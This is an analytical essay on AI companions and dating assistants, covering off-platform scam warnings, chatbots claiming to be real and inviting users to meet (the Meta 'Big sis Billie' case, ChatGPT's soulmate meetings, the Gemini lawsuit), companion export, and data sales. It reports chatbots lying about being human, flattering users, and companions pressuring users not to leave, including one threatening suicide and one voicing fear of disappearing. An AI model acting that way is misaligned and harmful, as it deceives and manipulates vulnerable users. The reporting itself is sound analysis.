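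The finding about trust applies better to dating, but it doesn't entirely support letting people leave. Freelancers and clients left the platform once they trusted each other, and dating matches probably do the same. In freelance work that trust often rests on a finished job, whereas a romance-baiter can create it with three weeks of kind messages. The Moscow result is more encouraging because it suggests that a platform offering real security can keep people without forcing them to stay.

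The comparison mostly fails for AI companions. The operator runs the companion, so a user can't bypass the operator by moving the conversation to text messages. The operator may even gain if she talks to the companion more.

### One warning, then help

In the earlier example, a woman's match asks for her WhatsApp number on the third day. Under this view, her assistant passes on the request and tells her plainly that Tinder will no longer see what he writes if they move, and that if she reports him to WhatsApp, the company will get only his last few messages. It suggests that she save the Tinder chat, have a video call soon and hold the first meeting in a public place. It also tells her that if he ever brings up money or investments, she should stop and talk to someone she trusts. If she still wants to send the number, the assistant sends it.

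The assistant doesn't ask the user to justify her decision to move off the platform, or repeat its warning the next morning. It should warn her again only if it learns something new. If her match mentions a trading site in the fifth week, for example, the assistant should speak up because she now faces a different decision. When the user herself wants to suggest the move, the assistant helps her write the invitation. If it can also arrange the meeting, there are further questions about how far it may act for her.

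In this example, the two views differ only in whether the assistant or the user sends the number. Having to type it themselves might make a few people reconsider, but it would irritate many others. Some might stop telling the assistant about their matches, and then it couldn't help them later. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

### The victim who expects the warning

The hardest case for this view is a user whom a fraudster has prepared for the warning. He has told her that dating apps warn everybody because they want to keep their subscribers, and she can't easily disprove this because the companies do have a financial interest. When the assistant warns her, it confirms what he told her to expect, so she dismisses the warning and asks the assistant to send him her number. If the assistant respects her choice, it helps a criminal isolate her.

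Romance-baiters usually ask to move off-platform before they have built much trust, so a warning on day three reaches most victims while they still have doubts. It doesn't help a woman who has already heard the scammer's explanation, which takes only a sentence or two. But refusing to send the number would fit his story just as well as a warning does, and she could still send it herself.

The woman wants a relationship, and she doesn't want to give her savings to a syndicate. If she doesn't know that the conversation is heading there, she is closer to the man on Mill's collapsing bridge than to someone taking a known risk. On day three the assistant can't tell whether the match is a scammer, because an honest match would also ask to move off the platform. The evidence is much stronger by the time the match has sent her to an unfamiliar trading site and she wants help moving her pension into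 it. Letting her choose where to talk doesn't oblige the assistant to help her send money, so it can refuse to help with the payment and tell her directly that this looks like fraud.

That reply works only if the assistant can still see what is happening. If it operates only inside the dating app, it can't see the trading site, and the warning on day three is the last one it can give. That warning should therefore cover money as well as the loss of moderation, although whether people act on warnings is a separate question.

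She could also set rules before she meets anyone. She could tell the assistant not to send a match her number until they have had a video call, or to remind her to ring her sister before she pays for anything. She could also have it wait a day before dropping a rule at her request, a delay she would have chosen when nobody was coaching her. She would still be free to type the number herself, and some victims would. People who hold this view accept that harm so that everyone else stays free to decide.

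## The case against companions that offer contact or a meeting

A companion's invitation to visit is closer to Mill's collapsing bridge than a dating match's request for a phone number is, because the companion can't be there to meet the user, however good the user is at judging people. People who hold the third position therefore want companions never to make the offer, even with a better warning.

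Critics say a companion must not claim to be a person, give out an address or phone number as its own, or invite a user anywhere. Bereaved families have made this case most forcefully. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after "prolonged abuse by AI chatbots" on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Her lawsuit accuses the company of programming its chatbots to pose as "a real person", a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

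Several American states have acted on the first part of the rule by requiring operators to disclose that a chatbot isn't human. Some researchers and campaigners want more. Hendrix (2025), in *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies*, gathered responses from nine of them, including Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on technology. Torney wants real consequences for AI systems that claim to be human or invite users to meet.

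### An address in New York

The death of Thongbue Wongbandue prompted the responses. His family gave Reuters his chats with a Meta chatbot, and *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) is based on those messages and on interviews with his wife and daughter. Wongbandue was a 76-year-old retired chef who lived in Piscataway, New Jersey. A stroke had ended his career, he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and his wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening for him.

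The chatbot, "Big sis Billie", was a persona Meta itself had created, and it appeared in his Facebook Messenger inbox above his chats with family and friends. The whole transcript is only about a thousand words long. His first message was the letter T, apparently a slip, and the chatbot began to flirt, though he never asked for romantic role-play. He called it his sister and said it should visit him in America. He also told it that he had had a stroke and was confused.

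The chatbot then declared feelings for him that went beyond sisterly love. He seemed surprised and suggested that they meet first. It offered to travel to New Jersey that weekend, and he said he could visit instead. He asked several times whether it was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" it answered. When he asked where it lived, it gave him a street address in New York, an apartment number and a door code.

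On 25 March 2025 he packed a suitcase. Linda thought someone meant to rob him, and the family spent the day trying to keep him at home. His daughter Julie argued with him by phone, and Linda hid the phone. The police said they could not stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking tag. He left that evening and fell near a car park in New Brunswick while hurrying to catch a train. He died of his injuries three days later.

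Julie believes he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not told him it was real. Nobody can be sure, since he had already ignored his wife, his daughter and the police. But they were trying to talk him out of visiting a friend, and none of them knew the friend was a chatbot until they opened Messenger the next day. He had asked the chatbot whether it was real, and of everyone he spoke to about the visit, only the chatbot could have told him there was nobody to visit.

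The fall was bad luck, but even if he had reached Manhattan safely, he would have been confused and alone at night, looking for an apartment where nobody was expecting him.

### Two dates with a soulmate

A month later, ChatGPT sent Micky Small, a screenwriter in her fifties from southern California, to a beach. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*, a story by the American broadcaster NPR published by Michigan Public, is based partly on transcripts she supplied. Small had been using ChatGPT for her scripts. In the spring of 2025 it began telling her about her past lives, took the name Solara and promised that she would soon meet a soulmate she had known in 87 of those lives.

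Small believes in past lives, but she says that she never prompted any role-play and that she repeatedly asked whether the claims were real. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, based on hundreds of pages of her logs, reports that the claims began when she asked how long she and ChatGPT had been working on stories. ChatGPT hinted at something much older, and she wanted to hear more. Her curiosity encouraged the story, but she had not agreed to treat it as fiction.

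ChatGPT set the meeting for 27 April, just before sunset, at a bench in a nature reserve near Santa Barbara. Small checked the spot in advance and found no bench, so ChatGPT moved the meeting to a city beach a mile away. She waited there in the cold and asked again whether her soulmate was coming. "She's real. She's coming," it replied. After dark, in her car, she asked what had happened. ChatGPT dropped the Solara voice and apologised if it had led her to expect something in real life. Then it resumed the Solara voice and said the soulmate was not ready.

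ChatGPT later named a bookshop in Los Angeles and a time, 3:14 pm on 24 May. Small went, and again nobody came. When she confronted ChatGPT, it replied that it had led her there twice.

A ban on companions giving out their own address would not have covered this case, because ChatGPT mostly promised meetings with somebody else. The rule has to include meetings with any person the system has made up. Small's experience also shows that a correction is of little use if the chatbot withdraws it a few messages later. She had the true answer in writing after the beach, but within a month she was waiting in a bookshop.

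OpenAI told both broadcasters that it trains its models to recognise distress and respond with care. It has since retired GPT-4o, the model Small used, which it had criticised as too flattering. OpenAI says GPT-5 cut flattering replies from 14.5% to under 6%. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News that models' tendency to flatter is almost impossible to control completely.

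### What the Gavalas family alleges

The third case rests on allegations that no court has yet tested. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Joel Gavalas sued Google on 4 March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, 36. The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* describes the claims in more detail. Jonathan Gavalas, who was going through a divorce in Florida, began using Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 for video games, shopping and travel. The suit alleges that Gemini took on a persona he had not asked for and was calling him its husband by September.

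Late that month, the family says, Gemini sent him to a storage site near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot that was to be its body. He drove about 90 minutes and arrived with knives, but no truck came. On 1 October it allegedly sent him back to get a medical mannequin from one of the storage rooms, saying the mannequin was its body. He could not get in. He died by suicide the next day, and his father alleges that Gemini had presented death as a way for him to be with it.

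Google responded that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times (SiliconANGLE, *Google responds to lawsuit alleging Gemini coached a man to kill himself*, 2026). The company added that its models are not perfect. A Google representative told the Miami Herald that the conversation was fantasy role-playing. The suit quotes an exchange in which Gavalas asked whether they were role-playing, and Gemini said no.

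Google and the family could both be quoting accurately, since a chatbot can describe itself as an AI one day and insist a few days later that the story is real. The complaint does not include full transcripts. The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit* mentions 2,000 pages of chat logs that the father found, so a court should be able to check the context of each quotation.

If the allegations are true, telling Gavalas that Gemini was an AI would not have been enough. The family says he believed that the AI was conscious and trapped, so he could accept that he was talking to a machine and still drive to Miami. He needed to hear that there was no truck, no robot and nothing to collect, and a rule that only covered claims of being human would not have required Gemini to tell him that.

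In mid-May 2026, Google asked the judge to dismiss the suit, the latest step publicly reported. According to *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (MLex, 2026), the company argues that the family's complaints about Gemini's design are really about its output, which raises difficult free-speech questions. *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) summarises the related argument that product liability law, which deals with defective goods, doesn't suit a chatbot's changing answers.

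### A journey that no chatbot proposed

In October 2026, a 49-year-old Brazilian building worker sold his possessions and travelled more than 2,100 kilometres by bus, about 36 hours, to find a woman he had fallen in love with online. He had followed a farmer called Jéssica on Facebook and the video app Kwai, according to *He travelled 2,000 km to meet the love of his life* (Ginzburg, 2026), a Hebrew report for the Israeli news site ynet. Jéssica had more than 300,000 followers, and in her videos she said she was looking for a man to share her farm, and that he would never need to work again. The man told a radio station that he had been lonely since his mother's death.

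He had no address for her and could not reach her. In Belo Horizonte he showed her picture to people in the street, then asked the radio station for help. Its staff told him that someone had made her with AI.

The report doesn't describe any conversation between him and a chatbot. Jéssica was a character in videos made for a large audience, so rules about what a companion may say would not have helped him, though a clear label on each video might have. His journey also shows how far someone will go without an address once he believes there is a person to find. Withholding an address is therefore weak protection if the companion still claims to be real.

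### What Meta's standards allowed

Horwitz also obtained *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a document of more than 200 pages that Meta's staff and contractors used when training its chatbots. It set out which answers were acceptable, and it did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users.

Meta's standards did not tell chatbots to say "I'm REAL", but they did not forbid it either. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz explains that an "acceptable" answer was not necessarily ideal, only one that would not lead Meta to adjust the model. A contractor who came across "I'm REAL" had no rule to mark it down under, which seems to be how it could survive. The standards even permitted plainly false medical advice, on the ground that no policy required information to be accurate. Meta's legal, policy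 and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

The standards also allowed romantic conversations with children. Meta removed that passage after Reuters asked about it, called it a mistake and said it was revising the rest. As of August 2025, Meta had not changed the provisions that let chatbots give adults false information or engage them in romantic role-play. Reuters also did not report any new limit on chatbots claiming to be real or proposing a meeting.

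Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter tried Big sis Billie and other Meta personas. They often suggested meeting in person, unprompted, and assured the reporter they were real people. Billie proposed a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan. Reuters gave no count of the chats, so the test doesn't show how common this was, but it does show that the personas could make such invitations without a confused man's garbled messages.

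Companies have a commercial reason to tolerate these offers, because a companion that admits it can't meet anyone is less exciting than one that suggests it can. Two people told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded product managers for moving too cautiously on companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Alison Lee, who formerly worked on responsible AI at Meta, said that the surest way to keep people using a product is to exploit their wish to feel seen and affirmed.

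### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Other developers have published rules that take the opposite approach. OpenAI's Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, has listed honesty and transparency among its five main values since October 2026. The spec is based on faithfulness to what people intend, so a user's request for a story matters a good deal. But Small was asking because she wanted to know the truth, so assuring her that an invented woman was on her way was not faithful to her intentions.

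Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, a company that builds on Claude may give it another name and personality, but Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. Role-play the user has set up doesn't count as lying, because the honesty rules apply to sincere statements.

The model then has to judge whether the question is sincere. A user three chapters into writing a ghost story may have her heroine ask "Are you real?" and want the ghost to say yes. Wongbandue asked repeatedly after telling the chatbot he was confused, and almost anyone reading the transcript would see that his question was sincere. These documents also bind only the companies that wrote them, so an operator who builds a companion on another model can ignore both.

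### The role-play defence

Defenders of companions can reply that the strict rule would spoil make-believe that adults have chosen. A woman writing a romance with her companion wants a lover who says "come over", and she knows it is fiction. If the companion instead reminds her that it has no body whenever such a line would come up, it ruins the scene and treats her as a child.

Most users seem to be in her position. Robert Mahari, a legal scholar at Stanford, told Hendrix that most people who use AI companions probably don't believe they are human. The companions meet some need, and many users find them comforting. On this view, a rule for everyone would deprive many people of pleasure to protect a few, even though we don't censor love stories just because an occasional reader takes one literally.

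Defenders also argue that companies already tell users what they are talking to. Character.AI says it prominently informs users that its characters aren't real people, and Meta's chats open with a notice. In their view, an adult who sees the notice and carries on has accepted the fiction. Horwitz's own remark about scale can also support the defence, because any product that reaches three billion people will be involved in some tragedies, including some that good design could not have prevented.

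This argument is strong in the case of the woman with the romance, but very little of it applies to Wongbandue. He never chose a story. He typed one letter, talked to what he took to be a sisterly friend, and proposed that they meet before things went any further. The chatbot introduced the romance. The apartment number, 404, looks like a joke to a reader who knows the story is fiction, because web servers return that code for a missing page, but Wongbandue had no reason to read it that way.

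A line at the top of the chat read "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate," but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the persona's name in small type, next to a blue tick that Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. The tick suggested that Billie was genuine, and the only direct answer to the man's question came from the chatbot, which told him in capitals that it was real.

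Mahari foresaw this weakness. He doubts that a one-line disclaimer will do much, partly because it is hard to ensure that the companion won't contradict it.

Consent also becomes less reliable over time. Ruchika Joshi of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, observed that illness, ageing or a personal crisis can make someone vulnerable who wasn't before. A man might understand that the companion is fictional when he signs up at 66 but no longer understand it ten years later, while his settings still record that he agreed.

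The defence does show that the strict rule is too broad. The woman's romance can keep the invitation without a real street address, because a flat above a bakery in an invented town serves the story just as well. Small's companion named a real beach and a time, and Gavalas's allegedly named a real storage site. Details like these let a user act on a story, and most private romances don't need them. A novelist who wants two characters to meet at a real railway station is a different case, as long as neither character is the user.

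### Reminders that hurt

If labels scroll away, one remedy is to repeat them. Livia Garofalo, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, told Hendrix that frequent, firm reminders are essential. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, two American researchers who study companion chatbots, have argued that this could backfire. An isolated person may feel supported only by the chatbot, and repeatedly telling her that it isn't human may make her lonelier. The reminders may also do little to weaken her attachment, because people become attached to chatbots while knowing that they aren't human.

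The argument is about likely effects, and an experiment could prove it wrong, but it fits some of the cases. According to Google, Gemini told Gavalas many times that it was an AI, and he became more deeply involved anyway. Small was devastated when ChatGPT dropped the Solara voice in the car park. She might have been less upset if it had told her the truth in early April, before weeks of promises.

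The objection is to reminders that nobody asked for, such as a notice every three hours to a woman who is telling her companion about her day. It applies much less to a true answer to a question. Someone who asks whether she can visit has raised the matter herself, and she may spend money or leave the house because of the reply. A companion can also answer kindly, by saying that it is an AI and can't meet her but is glad to go on talking, without adding that she ought to find some human friends.

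### "Can I come and see you?"

Suppose three people send a companion this same sentence. The first is an adult who set up a story weeks ago about a lighthouse keeper on an invented island. She has passed an age check and has often stepped out of the story to discuss the plot. The companion can stay in character: "Take the harbour path. I'll leave the lamp lit." It gives her no real place or date. If she then asks which train to catch, or whether the invitation is real, it leaves the story at once and says it is an AI and there is no lighthouse. She can resume the story whenever she likes.

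The second is an older man who has mentioned a stroke, muddles his dates and has asked twice whether the companion is real. The companion should start with a plain answer: "No. I'm a computer program, not a person, so I have no home and nobody would be there to meet you." It should ask him not to travel and find out whether he has packed or set off. If he is at home, it can suggest that he show the chat to his wife or daughter, who may be worrying about a friend they have never heard of. If he is out and lost, it should help him call his family or the emergency services.

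The companion must then keep to that answer. The romantic persona should not return ten minutes later, as Solara did, or the next morning. If he forgets the conversation and asks again, the companion should give him the same reply each time, without showing impatience.

The third is 14. A companion should never be in a romance with a child, so it should end any such story as well as answer the question. It might say, "I'm an AI, so there's nobody to visit, and I shouldn't have been playing your girlfriend. You haven't done anything wrong." Then it should ask why he wanted to come. He may be curious, unhappy at home, or thinking about suicide. According to the complaint described by Claims Journal, Sewell Setzer told a Character.AI chatbot that he would "come home right now" moments before he took his own life.

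So the companion shouldn't assume that "come and see you" always means a trip. If anything else in the conversation suggests despair, it should ask the boy directly whether he is thinking of hurting himself, encourage him to go to an adult he trusts straight away, and give him a crisis line such as 988 in the United States or Childline in Britain. The same goes for an adult who talks about joining the companion in its world. Saying "I'm not in your world" could make things worse, so the companion should say that there is no other world where they could meet.

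A companion often can't tell which of the three users it is talking to, because the user may be new, the service may not check ages, and the sentence is only six words long. It should then start by saying that it is an AI, has no home, and can't meet. If the user is an adult who wanted the lighthouse story, she loses one line of it and can say she wanted fiction. If the companion instead plays along with a confused man who believes the meeting is real, he could end up taking a night train to get there.

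A companion that is unsure whether to continue a story about meeting the user shouldn't ask "Shall we go on with the story?" and treat a yes as consent. A lonely man might agree to anything that kept the conversation going, and a 14-year-old would simply say yes. It is better evidence if the user had already set up the story and discussed it as a story, and the operator had checked the user's age. Practical talk about tickets, luggage or door codes should outweigh all of this evidence. An operator who can't make these distinctions reliably should apply the strict rule to everyone, even though this will spoil some good love scenes.

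## The case for letting users take a companion to other channels

If a user wants to text her companion from work, its operator can make that possible by giving it a phone line. Many companion users and some researchers who study the design of these products think she should be able to do this. She knows she is talking to an AI, and no stranger is trying to get her alone, so in their view she should be free to choose where to have the conversation.

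Supporters would also let users move a companion to another company. Users depend on the operator to keep the companion running, and the operator can change the model, raise the price or shut down. By contrast, a couple who have moved from Tinder to WhatsApp can keep talking if Tinder closes.

### Four requests and what each one moves

When the woman asks to talk somewhere else, she could mean any of four things.

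The simplest way to move a companion is to offer the same service on another channel. The operator links the user's account to a messaging app or a phone number. When she writes, the messaging company passes her text to the operator's server, and the same model answers. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 14 services that its interviewees used and found that ten already offered voice calls. As long as the operator attaches the new channel to her existing account, the companion keeps its memory and persona, and the operator's filters and the result of any age check still apply. A phone call can't show the app's on-screen AI label, so the companion would have to say aloud that it is an AI. The age check also covers only the account holder, and someone else may answer the phone.

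She may instead want the companion to contact her first. A language model produces nothing until a program runs it, so the operator has to set a trigger, such as 8 a.m. or a day without a message from her. The program then gives the model her recent chats and an instruction to write to her, and sends the result as a notification, a text or a call. The memory, persona, filters and age check don't change. But the operator chooses when a conversation starts, unless she can set the time herself.

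Taking the companion to a rival company is harder. She copies the instructions that describe its character and a record of their conversations, and gives both to the new company's model, which then plays the character. Only four of the 14 services let users export a full chat history, and if the record is too long for the new model to read at once, she has to shorten it. Because the new company uses a different model, the companion loses the turns of phrase that she may think of as its personality. The old operator's filters and age check no longer apply either. The new operator applies its own rules, which may be stricter or looser.

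Finally, she could run the companion on her own computer, using a model that anyone can download. She gives it the same texts, and from then on no company can read the chats, change the character or close it down. Nobody checks her age either. The model keeps whatever caution its developer trained into it, but it has no separate filter unless she installs one, and no staff will notice if she writes about suicide. If her disk fails and she has no backup, she loses the companion's memory.

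### Who moves a companion, and why

Some users already move their companions between platforms by hand. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) collected 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, analysed 43 survey responses and interviewed 13 people. Many of the interviewees were unhappy with changes to ChatGPT and had moved their companions to Claude, Grok, Gemini or Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. One had used a model on their own machine. None of the 13 had gone looking for a romance with an AI, and some had started with job applications or fiction. Eight volunteered that they were neurodivergent, and five valued having somewhere to talk without judgement.

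The results were mixed. One person's companion on Grok said the same things as before, "maybe a little less poetic". Another person had to accept that their companion would be a little different.

Ma and colleagues interviewed 17 adults who were or had been in a romance with an AI. The most common privacy fear, shared by 11 of them, was that other people would see the conversations. One woman ran her AI partner on her own machine for privacy. One man had moved his to a new service but kept the old chats because "that body is still part of her in a way". Another spent Valentine's Day outdoors with his AI girlfriend, using a telescope connected to his phone so that the AI could see the stars too. His human girlfriend was jealous and ruled out further dates and gifts. A companion that goes everywhere with its user affects other people in the user's life, but it seems that the couple should decide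 how to handle that, not the operator.

Teenagers also try to keep their companions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examines overreliance on companions using 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts. An AI classifier classified the posts as probably written by teenagers based on their text, but the researchers could not verify anyone's age. One user had copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters. Another thought a character recreated on a different service would not feel like the same companion. The researchers conclude that a copy of the data may not be enough and propose controls that let users transfer, pause, reset or end the relationship.

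Their study also describes users who had no easy way to leave. One kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. Another used an AI coding tool to build a replacement for the service rather than wait for it to come back.

People who post about their companions or volunteer for interviews are probably more attached than most, so these studies can't show how many users want to move a companion or whether moving one leaves them better off. They suggest that obstacles won't stop the most attached users. Lee and colleagues found that even changes people hated rarely ended the relationship. An operator that offers no export leaves these users to copy everything themselves, with no advice about the protections they lose by leaving.

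### When the operator changes the model

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's standard menu. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying users. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study compared the update to an unwanted breakup.

Lee and colleagues tracked the daily mood of the Reddit community before and after the release. Mood had been improving slightly, then began to worsen as posts became more negative and expressed less sense of control. A third of the discussion was about model changes or ways of coping with them. The study measured the forum's mood rather than its members' wellbeing, and users were also complaining about new guardrails, so the loss of GPT-4o may not explain the whole decline. Some people preferred GPT-5, including one who said their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

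OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o for good. Lee and colleagues had finished collecting data by then, so their findings describe reactions to the first withdrawal.

GPT-4o was also the model behind Micky Small's trips to meet a soulmate, and its flattery may have been part of what users missed. Export is a compromise. OpenAI can stop running a model it considers flawed, and users keep the memories and the character description. They can't keep GPT-4o itself, because OpenAI never published it for download.

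### When the operator goes bankrupt

Character.AI, the app that Sewell Setzer used, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform, including users' chats, up for sale. On 15 October, a coalition of 40 state attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale, according to *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

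In late November, 42 attorneys general objected to the terms of a planned sale of Character.AI users' chats. The sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The data included risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Under the terms, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or delete chats on request, and could resell the data.

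Some users had reason to expect privacy. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised a tester that anything shared would stay "just between you and me". For a time, users couldn't find out who was bidding for their chats. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that one bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed the day before Character.AI put it forward. The judge made Character.AI name the investment firm behind it, Octave Advisors.

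Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), dated 2 December, the company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says accounts, characters and chat histories will move to the new owner so that people can carry on without interruption, but under-18s' accounts and data will not be transferred. The court still has to approve the deal, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

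If the court agrees, an adult's companion will pass to a new owner even though she did not ask for the change. The buyer will not get teenagers' chats, but teenagers will not be able to keep using their accounts under the new owner. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI had already ended open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025. The company can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to minors, so the account of a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult could still go to the buyer.

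An export tool lets users save their companions before a sale like this. But it only copies the chats, so the buyer can still get the originals. Users also need a way to delete the originals, and some of Ma and colleagues' interviewees had trouble with that. One could erase his chat history only by deleting the character. Another deleted her account with an AI romance app and still got promotional texts.

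### Companions that pull users back

The case for moving a companion assumes that the user chooses freely, but some companions pressure their users. When one woman in Chen and Hiniker's study went to her boyfriend's city, her companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else and saying, "I could be better." Such messages might be harder to ignore on WhatsApp, next to messages from her boyfriend. When another woman tried to break up with her companion, it wrote that it would kill itself, which left her scared to try an AI relationship again.

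A user created the companion that threatened suicide and based it on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the operator may not have intended it to make such threats.

Rauh and colleagues' test of five apps gives clearer evidence of commercial design. Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for turning on notifications. When the testers said they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the characters expressed sadness or asked them to justify the decision. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!"

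Even the wish to move may start with the companion. Many of Lee and colleagues' interviewees said their companions had encouraged the transfer, and one companion wrote that it was afraid of disappearing. A user who moves a companion to rescue it is responding to pressure from the product. Knowing that the companion is an AI doesn't always remove that pressure. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot.

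### Safeguards that stay behind

A transfer can also remove protections, and some users move for that reason. One person Lee and colleagues interviewed readily moved a companion to other models when guardrails restricted it, and others praised Grok for having fewer guardrails. An adult whose love scenes kept triggering a filter may be glad to lose it. The loss is more serious for someone whose old service had flagged her as a suicide risk, because the new operator won't know about that unless she discloses it or it appears in her exported chats.

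Children could lose the most. Ma and colleagues found an underage mode on only five of the 14 services, so a teenager could easily leave for one without it. But the protection they left behind may have been weak. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study told a chatbot they were underage, and it continued the sexual role-play. None of these studies measured whether people were harmed after moving a companion, so nobody knows how large this risk is.

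### Contact on the user's schedule, and settings that travel

Supporters can accept these objections and still favor letting users take a companion to other channels. They reply that the user should set the schedule to avoid unwanted messages. The woman who wants to text from work might allow one message at lunchtime on weekdays. If she doesn't answer on Thursday, the companion sends nothing more until Friday lunchtime. Its messages don't ask who she is with or claim it has missed her, and she can stop them with one word.

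Chen and Hiniker similarly recommend companions that accept a breakup gracefully and match the user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it. An operator that profits from a user's attention has a reason to message her outside the hours she chose, but she can easily notice when it does.

To address the loss of safeguards, Namvarpour and colleagues propose a "companion harness", a layer of software around the model. The harness would hold the memories, the character description, the user's permissions and any age limits, and it would check each reply before sending it. Because these parts sit outside the model, an operator could replace the model and keep them. The user could pause the companion, which would stop all contact without deleting anything. She could also reset selected memories or transfer only the parts she wants to keep. The researchers have not yet tested the design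 and warn that greater ownership of a companion might deepen the user's attachment to it.

Moving these settings between rival companies is harder, because the new operator would have to rely on a file that the user may have edited. It could reasonably accept restrictions from the file but not permissions. A file marked "under 18" would switch on the child settings immediately, while one marked "adult" would still require a new age check. An adult should decide for herself whether to include a note about a past suicidal crisis. The note might help the new operator protect her, but it would also reveal a very private fact to another company.

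If a user runs the companion on her own computer, no operator can enforce limits on it. She could install a harness and set her own limits, or do without them, and an adult may reasonably take that risk. But a 14-year-old can download the same model, and then only the adults at home could notice.

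## How much a request to move says about intent

Both those who would keep strangers on the platform and those who would let adults leave agree that fraudsters ask to move early. They disagree about how much a request should count against the person who makes it. That depends on how often scammers ask and how often honest people do. Researchers have measured the rate for scammers reasonably well, but have only a rough idea of how often honest people ask.

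### What scammers asked the decoys

*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler et al., 2025) describes decoy accounts that an AI ran on Truth Social and Bluesky for seven weeks in the summer of 2025. The decoys had fictional lives and waited for strangers to write first. They attracted 4,725 scammer accounts. The AI talked with 568 of them, and staff approved its early replies and any change of channel.

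Scammers asked to move to another platform in 63.4% of conversations that lasted at least ten turns. WhatsApp made up 54.0% of the requests, Telegram 18.8% and Signal 8.7%. Scammers first mentioned another platform at a median of 11 messages. The paper also gives a median of 24 messages for the request, but elsewhere it uses that figure for the first phone number, which seems more likely to be what it measures.

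Payment apps and cryptocurrency addresses came up much later, at a median of 70 messages or more. In one conversation, the scammer asked to move to WhatsApp or Telegram in the 12th message, on the fifth day. They then discussed bitcoin on WhatsApp, and by day 12 the scammer was pressing the decoy to install a trading app from outside the official app store. The target therefore has to decide whether to move before seeing the most incriminating part of the conversation.

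About a third of the conversations moved to WhatsApp. Their median length was 55 messages if they began on Bluesky and 73 if they began on Truth Social, compared with 19 and 21 for those that stayed. This doesn't show that moving kept the scammers talking, because a conversation has to last long enough to move, and scammers may put more work into targets who seem promising. The researchers also shared eight WhatsApp accounts among 37 decoys. If a scammer who was already talking to one "Alex" asked a second Alex to switch, the system ended the second conversation, so some of the conversations that stayed were short only for that reason.

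The 63.4% is also limited by the study's design. The decoys were on general social networks, not dating apps, and the researchers designed them to seem lonely and trusting. Staff ended any conversation that didn't clearly look like a scam, so that honest strangers wouldn't confide in a machine. If they treated an early request to move as suspicious, the 63.4% would overstate how often scammers ask. Ending the other conversations also removed the closest thing to a comparison group.

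The figure has no comparison group of honest users, so it can't show whether a request to move is suspicious. Nearly all the scammers also made small talk, which isn't a warning sign because honest users do it too.

### How often honest people ask

Researchers who study ordinary dating treat moving off-platform as a success. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010), in *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating*, couldn't see which users of a dating site went on dates, so they counted a match when two people swapped a phone number or email address, or wrote something like "let's meet". This usually took several emails.

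*What Happens After You Both Swipe Right* (Zhang and Yasseri, 2016) provides the closest thing to a comparison group. It covers about 1.06 million conversations on an American dating app in which both people had written. Phone numbers appeared in 19% of them, at a median of 22 messages. The abstract's claim that a majority led to an exchange of phone numbers within 20 messages contradicts the paper's results.

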